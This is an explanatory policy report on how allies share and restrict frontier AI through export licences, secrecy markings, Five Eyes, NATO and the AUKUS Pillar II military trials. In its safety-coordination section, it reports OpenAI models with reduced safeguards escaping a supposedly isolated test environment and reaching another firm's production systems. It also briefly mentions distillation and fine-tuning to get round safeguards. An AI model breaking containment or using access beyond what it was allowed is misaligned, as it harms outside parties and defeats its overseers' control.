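# Military alliances as channels for sharing and restricting advanced AI

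## What allies can share in AI, and how a government controls it

Military allies have shared weapons, intelligence and technical secrets for generations, and they now share artificial intelligence through the same channels. Access is uneven because very few countries can build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and their governments decide who else may use them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy.

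### What can change hands

Those users had hosted access, meaning they used the models over a network while the models stayed with the developer. A government can also share, or let its companies share, finished military applications, training data, chips, test results, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). An official approving a transfer needs to know whether the giver can take back what was shared, whether the receiver can copy it, and what the giver has to disclose in the process.

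| Item | Can the giver take it back? | Can the receiver copy it? | What must the giver reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished military application | No, but the giver can stop updates | With difficulty, unless it has the source code | Error rates, limits, connections to other equipment |
| Training data | No | Yes | What its sensors or agents collected, and often how |
| Chips | No, but the giver can stop the next shipment | Not in practice, though it can resell them | Almost nothing about its own models |
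| Model weights | No | Yes | Nearly the whole model |
| Hosted access | Yes, at once | In part, by training on the answers | The model's answers |
| Test results | No, though they go out of date | Yes | The model's abilities and weaknesses |

A finished application might be software that detects mines in sonar images. The supplier would normally deliver it as object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which runs but does not readily show how it was built. The supplier cannot take back a copy on an ally's ship, but it keeps some control through maintenance. The software becomes less accurate as the things it has to recognise change, and the ally cannot easily retrain it without the data and the source code. The supplier also has to be frank about how often the software errs and in what conditions, or the ally's commanders have no basis for relying on it.

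Training data reveals more about the country that shares it. A set of sonar recordings, for example, shows what that country's sensors can detect and perhaps where they were. A promise to delete the recordings offers little protection, because a model trained on them keeps what it learned.

The worry with chips is that buyers will resell them. Buyers cannot copy them, because almost no country has a factory that can make them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power for training and running AI. A government that ships chips to a friendly country therefore relies on that country's customs enforcement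 as well as its good faith.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with publicly downloadable weights, points out that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can get round the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Transferring the weights confidentially to one ally is safer than publishing them, but only as safe as that ally's computer security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, describes two ways to share a jointly trained model. Users in every member state could connect to one central service, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed body in each state, which would run it locally and could adapt it. The paper argues that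 local copies would be faster and more efficient. They would also keep working after a quarrel with Washington, which makes them attractive to allies but harder for the United States to control.

Hosted access is the one item in the table that a giver can withdraw completely. A rival can still partly copy a hosted model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, cites analysts who see other explanations for those companies' progress. Hosted access reveals more about the ally than about the giver, because the ally's questions pass through a foreign company's computers. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could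 study attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A defence ministry that wants to ask about holes in its own networks has reason to object to such retention.

Allies can easily share the results of AI tests, but the results are hard to produce because testers need their own access to the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classifies that access by depth. Black-box testers put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box testers also get a limited view of its internal workings, and white-box testers can examine its weights, architecture, training data and development documents. The risks the paper lists include model theft, stolen credentials and testers who keep their access after the work is over. The paper deals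 with private evaluators, but a developer faces much the same risks when the tester works for an allied government.

In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US Commerce Department counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), avoided part of this problem by testing a Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish the weights anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated corporate network, where a full intrusion took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers still needed access that ordinary customers do not get, because they ran the American models with system-level safeguards off to measure the most the models could do.

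### Licences, nationality and secrecy markings

A US company that wants to send controlled technology abroad may need an export licence, which is the government's permission to send it to a particular country or person. Two sets of rules determine whether it needs one. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items with possible military uses, including AI chips. Image-recognition software for a factory would fall under the EAR, while a version adapted to guide a missile would fall under the ITAR. Much trade with Australia and Britain, the US partners in the AUKUS pact, is now exempt from the ITAR licence requirement.

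Under federal regulation (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, informally called a deemed export, though releasing object code does not. Shipping Solutions, a vendor of export software, warns employers that even a conversation can count. According to the bureau's explainer, *What is a deemed export?*, the rule does not cover permanent residents, people with protected status, or fundamental research, the kind that scientists ordinarily publish.

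Export controls can complicate joint teams because of members' nationalities. For example, an engineer working in California on a visa might have been born in Iran and become a Canadian citizen, then a British one. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR treat releasing controlled technology to her as an export to Britain, her most recent country of citizenship. ITAR treat it as an export to every country where she holds or has ever held citizenship, including Iran. Her British citizenship might therefore be enough for her to work on a civilian AI project under the EAR but not on a military one under ITAR.

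Hosted access fits these rules badly because only questions and answers cross the network. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The June order took the opposite position. It was an is-informed letter, by which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without issuing a general rule. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the department's claim of authority over access novel, and adds that a bill then before Congress would have granted that authority. For an ally, the form of the order matters as much as the legal theory, because its officials can read a general rule and plan around it, but not a letter to another country's company.

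Licences mostly concern companies, while markings on government documents determine what an ally may see. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars disclosure to any foreign government without the consent of the agency that produced the information, and US Intelligence Community policy extends the bar to coalition partners. REL TO, short for "releasable to", allows disclosure to the countries listed after it. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* requires the list to start with the United States and continue in alphabetical order, so a paper for the AUKUS partners would carry the line REL TO USA, AUS, GBR. Adding a country later requires new approval. Britain has its own version, "UK Eyes Only".

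Under the US Department of Defense's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, staff should consider REL TO before they apply NOFORN, which suggests that officials use the stricter marking too readily. The guidance also bars green-card holders from NOFORN material, although the deemed-export rule exempts them. A permanent resident could therefore lawfully write a model's source code under the EAR but not read a NOFORN intelligence report on the model's purpose.

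### Sharing with allies, denying rivals, denying allies

Governments use these instruments to share technology with allies and keep it from rivals, and sometimes to keep it from allies too. A government may withhold technology from an ally because it wants to stay ahead, wants leverage, or doubts that the ally can keep a secret.

A rule aimed at rivals can easily restrict allies too. The June order rested partly on a provision about diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreign person. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* says the order was significant because it failed to distinguish allies from adversaries. Excluding allies also does not guarantee that rivals are kept out. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, mentions reports that China had obtained access to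 Mythos anyway.

Denial can also be partial or temporary. The order lasted only 18 days, and Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts it will lead to a subtler arrangement in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access after it lifted the controls, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An ally in either position still has a model to use, but it would be rash to make the defence of a power grid depend on it.

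### Safety coordination and interoperability

A project can deliver safety coordination without military interoperability, or the reverse. Safety coordination is joint work by states to reduce the risk of AI accidents, misuse or loss of control, for example through shared testing, incident reports or agreed limits. Military interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to operate together, with equipment that exchanges data and crews that follow compatible procedures.

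AUKUS Pillar II, the part of the pact that develops advanced military technology other than nuclear-powered submarines, is mainly about interoperability. The Australian Department of Defence describes its mission as faster delivery of advanced capabilities, "with a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives", and expects the results to make the three militaries better able to operate together. The first signature project, which ministers announced on 30 May 2026, will supply payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles from 2027. The project will have met its aim if all three navies' vehicles work together flawlessly, but the partners will learn whether the vehicles' autonomous functions fail safely only if they test for failures and tell each other what they find. In the Kimi K3 assessment, by contrast, two governments learned about a common danger without making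 any military equipment more interoperable.

Sharing AI with allies can conflict with controlling it. Giving a model's weights to several allied militaries would help them operate together, but it would also create more places to steal the weights from. However, the London think tank Chatham House argues in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that restricting allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

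Some safety work does not require access to frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed to be isolated, had reached the production systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a failure of containment. Any organisation can practise containment on its own machines, so allies with no frontier developer could still trade methods and incident reports. Uppsala University (2026) likewise treats Sweden's dependence on revocable foreign access as a separate issue from the safety of the models. A guaranteed supply of American models would ease that dependence without making the models safer.

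### Who has the models and the chips

By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. US allies were further behind. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, compared with 147 for OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner.

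China has stayed close to the AI frontier in 2026 but has not caught up. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Kimi K3 did better and ranked third in the world in July. By mid-September, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed it down to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026).

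Hardware is at least as concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei, China's best-known chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year. Washington therefore grants access to models and American-designed chips, which most of its allies must request, but it depends on a Taiwanese company to manufacture the chips.

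An ally that Washington turns down can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Chinese companies now lead in publishing open-weight models, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model once an ally has its own copy.

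## Choosing the forum: bilateral agreements, AUKUS, Five Eyes or NATO

A government with AI to share can usually choose the forum for sharing it. Britain, for example, can deal with the United States alone, bring in Australia through AUKUS, use the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which adds Canada and New Zealand, or go to NATO, which has 32 members. The choice determines who has to agree before the AI is shared and who sees it afterwards.

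| Forum | Members | Legal basis | Who must agree? | Secrecy | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | Two | Anything from a joint statement to a treaty | Both governments | As strict as the two choose | Military projects, data exchange, model testing |
| AUKUS Pillar II | Australia, UK, US | Leaders' statements (the AUKUS treaties cover submarines) | All three | High; documents can carry a three-country marking | Builds military systems |
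| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | Intelligence agreement of 1946, later extended | No joint vote; each agency releases its own material | Very high | Security guidance and warnings |
| NATO | 32 | North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 | All 32, by consensus | Shared classified network, but members keep their most sensitive material off it | Principles, standards, support for start-ups, software for its own headquarters |

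How much allies share has little to do with the legal basis of their alliance. Under the Five Eyes agreement, which stayed secret until 2010, Britain and the United States exchange signals intelligence by default. The North Atlantic Treaty is public and binds its members to defend one another, but it does not require them to share any particular technology.

### Bilateral agreements and the UK–US partnership

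Bilateral agreements are the quickest to make, and Britain announced four on AI between August and November 2026. The one with Ukraine involves the most sensitive material. According to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data. The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* with Ukraine also covers jointly developed models and "joint assurance", in which the two governments check together whether systems work as they should. Ukraine is not in AUKUS, Five Eyes or NATO, but it probably has better data on drone warfare than any of their members.

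The agreement with Canada is closer to safety coordination. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries' AI institutes to keep cooperating and to share more information on frontier risks, and they may also coordinate evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued in November, covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

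The UK-US partnership on AI and autonomy, announced on 22 September, is loosely defined. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) describes "the launch of work" on a partnership, not a signed agreement. The two countries' stated aims are to protect critical national infrastructure, "from sea lanes to air space", detect threats, deter adversaries, and deliver trusted AI systems that work with each other's forces. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted the next day that the government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects.

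The UK Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID) and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office will do the work. RAID reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, its first tasks include processing intelligence data faster and using AI in military planning, and it has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. The Pentagon office exists to speed up the use of data and AI across the US armed forces.

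According to the announcement, the partnership will build on AUKUS, under which Britain and the United States had just fired a torpedo from a British undersea drone. It adds a direct link between the two offices responsible for getting AI into service and extends the work to domestic airspace and infrastructure. Because the partnership leaves out Australia, the two governments can proceed without Australian approval, but they may have to clear and adapt what they build before an Australian crew can use it.

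### Five Eyes

In every Five Eyes country except the United States, the national cyber security centre is part of the agency that intercepts foreign communications, so the partners' public work on AI has been about security. In April 2024, agencies from all five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. They advised operators to check a model before using it, isolate and harden the storage of its weights, log its inputs and outputs, and have outside experts look for weaknesses. In May 2025, most of the same agencies published guidance on protecting training data, including from attackers who "poison" it with false or malicious examples.

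The Five Eyes partners treated AI more urgently in 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, reports that they issued a rare joint call to action for organisations facing threats from frontier AI. The Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), issued in August after a meeting of the five countries' security ministers, has a separate section on AI and national security.

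The guidance is advice to anyone who runs AI systems, and it does not oblige partners to give each other models. The agencies may exchange more valuable things in secret, such as details of attacks on AI companies, but outsiders cannot judge that.

### NATO's principles, test centres and purchases

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021. Its members committed themselves to six principles of responsible use for any military AI they develop or consider deploying:

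- **Lawfulness:** they will follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** humans remain clearly responsible for what the system does.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and review the system to an appropriate degree.
- **Reliability:** the system has well-defined uses, and someone tests it for those uses throughout its life.
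- **Governability:** operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users take steps to reduce unintended bias.

The principles are a baseline for national policies, and NATO cannot stop a member from ignoring them. Members may also do the testing and certification themselves, so one ally may not accept another's certificate. A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with representatives from governments, universities, companies and civil society, leads NATO's efforts to put the principles into practice.

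NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, largely because of generative AI. The revision mentions frontier models and describes them as multi-purpose. The reliability principle is harder to apply to such models because nobody can test them for every use a headquarters might find. Members also agreed to work towards an alliance-wide system for testing AI, to make their AI systems more interoperable, and to include AI in the process through which NATO sets targets for each member's military capabilities.

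Centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) will do some of the testing. DIANA, a NATO agency, runs competitions for companies developing technology with both civilian and military uses. NATO's *Innovation and technology* lists it alongside a separate €1 billion fund that invests in start-ups. A small company can therefore get help with a product and access to a military customer without first winning a conventional defence contract.

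NATO bought the Maven Smart System, a finished product from the US company Palantir, for its own headquarters. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets and plan operations. The purchase took six months from requirement to contract, among the fastest in the alliance's history, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NATO's technology agency, NCIA. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that there was no competition, which may be one reason for the speed. The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and has clearance to run on NATO's classified network. It can work with any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).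 NATO could therefore replace an American model inside Maven fairly easily, but replacing Maven itself would be much harder.

Most of the measures NATO added in 2025 and 2026 were meant to speed up the supply and adoption of new technology. At the Hague summit in 2025, leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. At Ankara in July 2026, they endorsed a package to help newer suppliers expand production, and NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* said that the allies were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington's control over access to such models was a concern surrounding the summit. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Eleven takeaways from the NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026) warned that allies might find it harder to agree on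 the cloud and the models than on other equipment.

The principles remain in force, but the language around them has softened. In 2024 the allies said NATO should adopt AI "in accordance with" them. In its Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026, NATO (2026) committed to accelerating the use of AI "with consideration for" them. One phrase in a digital services strategy is weak evidence of a policy change, but it fits a wider pattern. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, argues that the second Trump administration has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy in order to compete with China. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would comply with the principles. A government that still wants that assurance would do better to require compliance in the contract or test the weapons itself.

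### Small groups and large ones

A government deciding whether to release material must assess two recipients in AUKUS and 31 in NATO. Strict security in France or Norway does not protect material that also goes to a member the government trusts less. Türkiye is the standard example. The United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 because it had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. According to the Atlantic Council, US law still blocks delivery of the aircraft until the US government certifies that Türkiye no longer has the missiles. Türkiye remained a full member of NATO throughout, so the United States can share with the whole alliance only what it is willing to share with Türkiye.

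A small group is safer for sharing model weights, but a large group can spread its standards to more countries. NATO's digital strategy is generally advisory for member states but mandatory for any country that joins the shared networks used in NATO-led operations. Through those networks, a common rule on labelling data or controlling access to it could reach 32 armed forces, compared with three under AUKUS. This wider reach matters for safety coordination because a good method for testing AI reveals little that is secret and becomes more useful as more countries adopt it.

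Governments can reduce the trade-off by combining forums. Not every NATO activity has to include every ally. The alliance's quantum technology network has 24 of the 32 allies as members, plus six partner countries. Five Eyes agencies also invite other countries to join their public guidance. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries, including Japan and South Korea, endorsed British-led guidelines on secure AI development.

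### Why allies accept dependence

The best-known explanation for why states tie themselves to stronger allies comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Snyder argued that every ally fears both abandonment, in which its partner leaves the alliance or fails to support it when needed, and entrapment, in which it is dragged into a conflict over a partner's interests that it does not share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. An ally that shows great loyalty is less likely to lose its partner's support, but it will find it harder to stay out of its partner's wars. The ally that needs the alliance more usually worries more about abandonment, so it makes more concessions.

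NATO's purchase of Maven fits this account. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that the alliance committed to American software during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the alliance's own future. Allies who feared an American withdrawal had reason to make joint operations with US forces easier. But NATO may also have chosen Maven simply because it was available and, as Rozouvan reports, already in use in nine NATO countries. It is unclear from the purchase alone which reason mattered more.

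In 2026, Spain behaved as Snyder would expect of a country that feared entrapment. The Spanish government refused to let US aircraft use bases in Spain for the war against Iran, and President Trump responded with renewed economic threats. Refusing would be even harder for a government whose military planning ran on American software.

AI also complicates Snyder's argument. A nervous ally normally protects itself against abandonment by moving closer to its partner, but if that means relying on hosted models, the partner gains a new and very quick way to abandon it. Cole and Wilkinson report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" and concern among some policymakers that Britain is deepening its dependence on an untrustworthy ally. Britain has nevertheless gone ahead with the US partnership. It has also made agreements with Ukraine, Canada and Norway that give it other partners, though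 none of the three can replace the United States as a supplier of frontier models.

Some Europeans want a more thorough solution. ICDS argues that the European allies must be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. Its separate commentary, *NATO After Ankara* (2026), argues that they also need to be able to act through NATO without an American veto. That would mean changing how NATO makes decisions, and because NATO decides by consensus, the United States would have to agree to the change.

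### A worked choice: sharing a tool that finds software flaws

Suppose the British government has an AI tool that finds flaws in software and wants its allies to benefit. The tool is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Its results are also sensitive, because each flaw is a way into somebody's network until the manufacturer fixes it. Britain therefore needs partners who can store the results securely and will agree on when to tell the manufacturer. Agreeing on this can be difficult because intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret to exploit it.

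Five Eyes is the best fit. Its agencies already exchange material this sensitive, and most of them handle both espionage and cyber defence, so the people who must agree on disclosure work in the same organisation. AUKUS would exclude Canada and New Zealand for little gain in security, although it would make sense if the tool were meant only for AUKUS equipment. A trial with the United States alone would be a reasonable first step. If the tool ran on an American model, such a trial might also be unavoidable, because Britain could need US permission to share the tool in any forum.

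**If Japan must be included,** Britain should add a bilateral agreement with Tokyo. One cyber tool does not justify admitting Japan to Five Eyes, which would raise a far larger question about intelligence sharing. Britain could start with hosted access, which it can withdraw, and hand over a copy later if the arrangement works. The G7, which includes Japan, might eventually offer another route. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports talks on a "trusted partners" scheme.

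South Korea is not in the G7, so it would need its own bilateral agreement. A single three-way agreement with Japan and South Korea would be simpler but more fragile. In 2019 Seoul announced that it would end its intelligence-sharing pact with Tokyo during a dispute over trade and wartime history, and it backed down only at the last moment. With separate agreements, a dispute between Japan and South Korea would not interrupt either country's work with Britain. Both countries are NATO partners, and NATO's 2024 strategy allows for cooperation with partners on AI risks, but partners have no vote and no automatic access to NATO secrets.

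If Türkiye must be included, NATO is the natural forum, and Britain should share less. Türkiye, like any other member, can block a decision, so the allies could not easily set up a NATO-wide service that excluded it. Britain could instead let NATO's own technical staff run the tool and send each member only the flaws found in that member's systems. Türkiye would get the protection without receiving the tool or a list of its neighbours' weaknesses. NATO already has some experience of working this way with a private supplier. *Nato samarbeider med OpenAI om datasikkerhet* (ABC Nyheter, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI would cooperate with the alliance on digital security. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise that month with the company's help.

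For flaws in widely used commercial software, Britain may not need to share the tool. It can report each flaw to the manufacturer, whose update will protect users in Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, as well as those in Russia and China.

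## Developing military AI together: the record of AUKUS Pillar II

The purpose of AUKUS Pillar II is to build tools jointly, which is more complicated than handing an ally a finished one. Since April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States have tested jointly developed AI on drones, ground vehicles and a patrol aircraft. They now plan to supply equipment for one another's undersea vehicles. The public record does not show any of the jointly developed AI in routine service, although officials say much of the work is secret.

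### How Pillar II works

Pillar II operates mostly through the three countries' own defence departments. Working groups of officials and scientists run the experiments. Brookes reports in *AUKUS Pillar II* that the group for AI and autonomy had 70 members at the time of the first trial. Each country then buys equipment through its normal procurement system. David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in Australia, defended this arrangement in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in June 2026. He said that too many innovation programmes had struggled because they worked in isolation, and that a project needs "an owner at the end" who wants the equipment. But the arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to tell what Pillar II costs. Australia's 2023 budget gave it A$151.6 million over several years, but Nockels thinks contracts for the signature project will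 probably cover other work too.

The partners also run innovation challenges, in which they put the same military problem to companies in all three countries. The 2025 challenge, on communicating with and controlling undersea vehicles, drew more than 275 submissions.

Pillar II began with four technology areas. In April 2022 the partners added four more: hypersonic weapons (with defences against them), electronic warfare, innovation, and information sharing. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS Pillar II growing too quickly* objected that innovation and information sharing were not technologies, and that the partners should have made progress on the original four areas before announcing more. The Australian Department of Defence now lists six areas: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonics.

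This narrowing is smaller than it looks, because the shorter list keeps every technology and drops only innovation and information sharing. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) already listed six priority areas that August, while *Impact and effort*, a January 2026 brief from the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, still listed eight workstreams. The partners did more to focus Pillar II when they chose a single signature project in May 2026.

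### Trials in the air and on land

On 28 April 2023 officials from the three countries gathered at Upavon, an airfield in southern England, to watch the first AI trial. Drones and other equipment from all three countries worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time. Janes lists two types of drone, a robotic ground vehicle and several armoured vehicles, including a Challenger 2 tank.

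The partners exchanged trained AI models and their training data, and ran the models on one another's drones. They also retrained jointly developed models during the flight so that the drones could recognise new targets. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) describes this as retraining "at the edge", meaning on or near the aircraft instead of in a distant data centre. Retraining in flight is useful because an enemy can change its vehicles or camouflage faster than a laboratory at home can update a model. It also complicates safety testing, because the retrained model is not exactly the one that the testers approved.

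Australia credited the trial with "several world firsts", while the US Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* called them firsts only "for the trilateral". The trial showed that three armed forces could exchange and alter models during an operation. The US announcement gives no detection rate, false alarm count or retraining time, so outsiders cannot judge how well those models worked.

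A later trial was called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE). A contested environment is one where an enemy interferes with equipment, for example by jamming its signals. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), the partners carried out red teaming, in which testers attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. This is the closest that any publicly known Pillar II activity comes to safety coordination. The testers were mainly interested in enemy attacks, but a vehicle that handles jamming badly may also perform badly after an ordinary fault, such as a broken antenna.

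The UK government claimed the world's first use of autonomy and AI sensing "in a real-time military environment" for a different trial. It took place in the United States in February and March 2024 during Project Convergence, an exercise led by the US Army. Savage and Majumdar reported in *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* that several uncrewed aircraft from each country flew in the same airspace. The partners ran their AI algorithms in sequence to help detect targets and support decisions. A human operator could then locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground. The government's claim is hard to accept as a world first, since AI-enabled drones had also been tested in the war in Ukraine, but it makes more sense as a first for AUKUS.

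By July 2025 the exercises were more ambitious. At Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia, the partners used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing. A military headquarters directed the simulated strikes and reconnaissance. In other trials, operators in Australia and the United States took control of each other's vehicles, and an Australian centre controlled Excalibur, a large British undersea vehicle, while it was in British waters. Remote control does not necessarily require much AI, but a navy has to let a foreign operator command its equipment.

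### Hunting submarines from an Australian aircraft

Talisman Sabre 2025 also included the best public example of the partners pooling data. For the first time, they deployed jointly developed AI algorithms on an Australian P-8A, a submarine-hunting patrol aircraft. All three countries fly the P-8A, so an algorithm that works on one country's aircraft could be useful to the others.

The data comes from sonobuoys, floating sensors that pick up underwater sound and send it to an aircraft by radio. A P-8A can drop many of them, and together they send back more data than a crew can easily examine. The algorithms collected and analysed data from all three nations' sonobuoys. The Australian Department of Defence does not explain how data from British and American buoys reached the Australian aircraft, or whether the partners also pooled older recordings to train the algorithms.

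The algorithms ran on the aircraft, so a crew far out at sea does not have to send large recordings to a data centre and wait for the answer. Running them on board also means that Australia physically holds software that Britain and the United States helped to write.

The department has not described what the operator sees. Nockels said that the algorithm helped to process large volumes of data and "supported enhanced decision making". The department added that the forces could locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but gave no figures. Both descriptions suggest that the software points out suspicious sounds and the crew decides how to respond. If the screen shows only the word "submarine", and not how confident the software is, the crew has little reason to question it.

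Each partner has to trust the others in several ways:

- Australia must trust that foreign buoys measure sound accurately and that software written partly abroad has no hidden faults. It also needs evidence that the algorithms work in its own waters, because temperature, salinity and depth change how sound travels.
- Britain and the United States must trust Australia to keep their sonar data secret.
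- All three must trust that the others have been frank about gaps in the training data. A navy might withhold recordings of its own submarines, or of a foreign submarine that it followed secretly, and the algorithm could then be worse at recognising those vessels.

The researcher Gerald Mako warns in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* that if partners share data unevenly, their systems may behave differently in the same conditions, and crews may lose confidence in shared equipment. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will* recommends being open about tiers of access. A partner that cannot receive raw data could still receive confidence levels and a way to challenge an assessment. This would suit a country outside the core group but give it less chance to find out why the software was wrong.

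### The 2026 exercises and the signature project

The partners' exercises in 2026 concentrated on connecting equipment. In March, a shared command hub at Salisbury Plain in Britain let them exchange mission and sensor data from drones in near real time. The six-week Exercise Lanternfish practised protecting cables and other equipment on the seabed. Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026) reports that the navies also worked on common operating procedures. Some of the vehicles were autonomous, but a human pilot controlled others remotely, so the exercise was not entirely a test of AI. More undersea trials followed off Hawaii in July.

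Much of this work contributes to the signature project on payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, meaning the equipment they carry, such as sensors or weapons. According to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), Australia unveiled payloads in October that can deliver supplies, sea mines or aerial drones, and some went to an AUKUS exercise off San Diego that month.

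Nockels explained that in the first phase, each country will develop payloads separately, through its own national system, and concentrate on a different type of effect. The partners can then buy one another's payloads and fit them to their own vehicles. Australia will use payloads already under consideration for its national programme, which should help it meet the 2027 delivery date. The three countries will design and produce payloads together only in later phases.

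The hard part of the first phase is making the payloads interchangeable. An Australian payload has to fit inside a British vehicle, draw the right power and exchange data with its software. On 13 September 2026, the British and US navies launched an inert Mk 48 torpedo from Excalibur at a test range in Scotland to prove that the weapon and vehicle could work together. The US Navy had approved the project only in February. The United States and Australia had jointly developed the torpedo (Rafidiarimanda, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, 2026).

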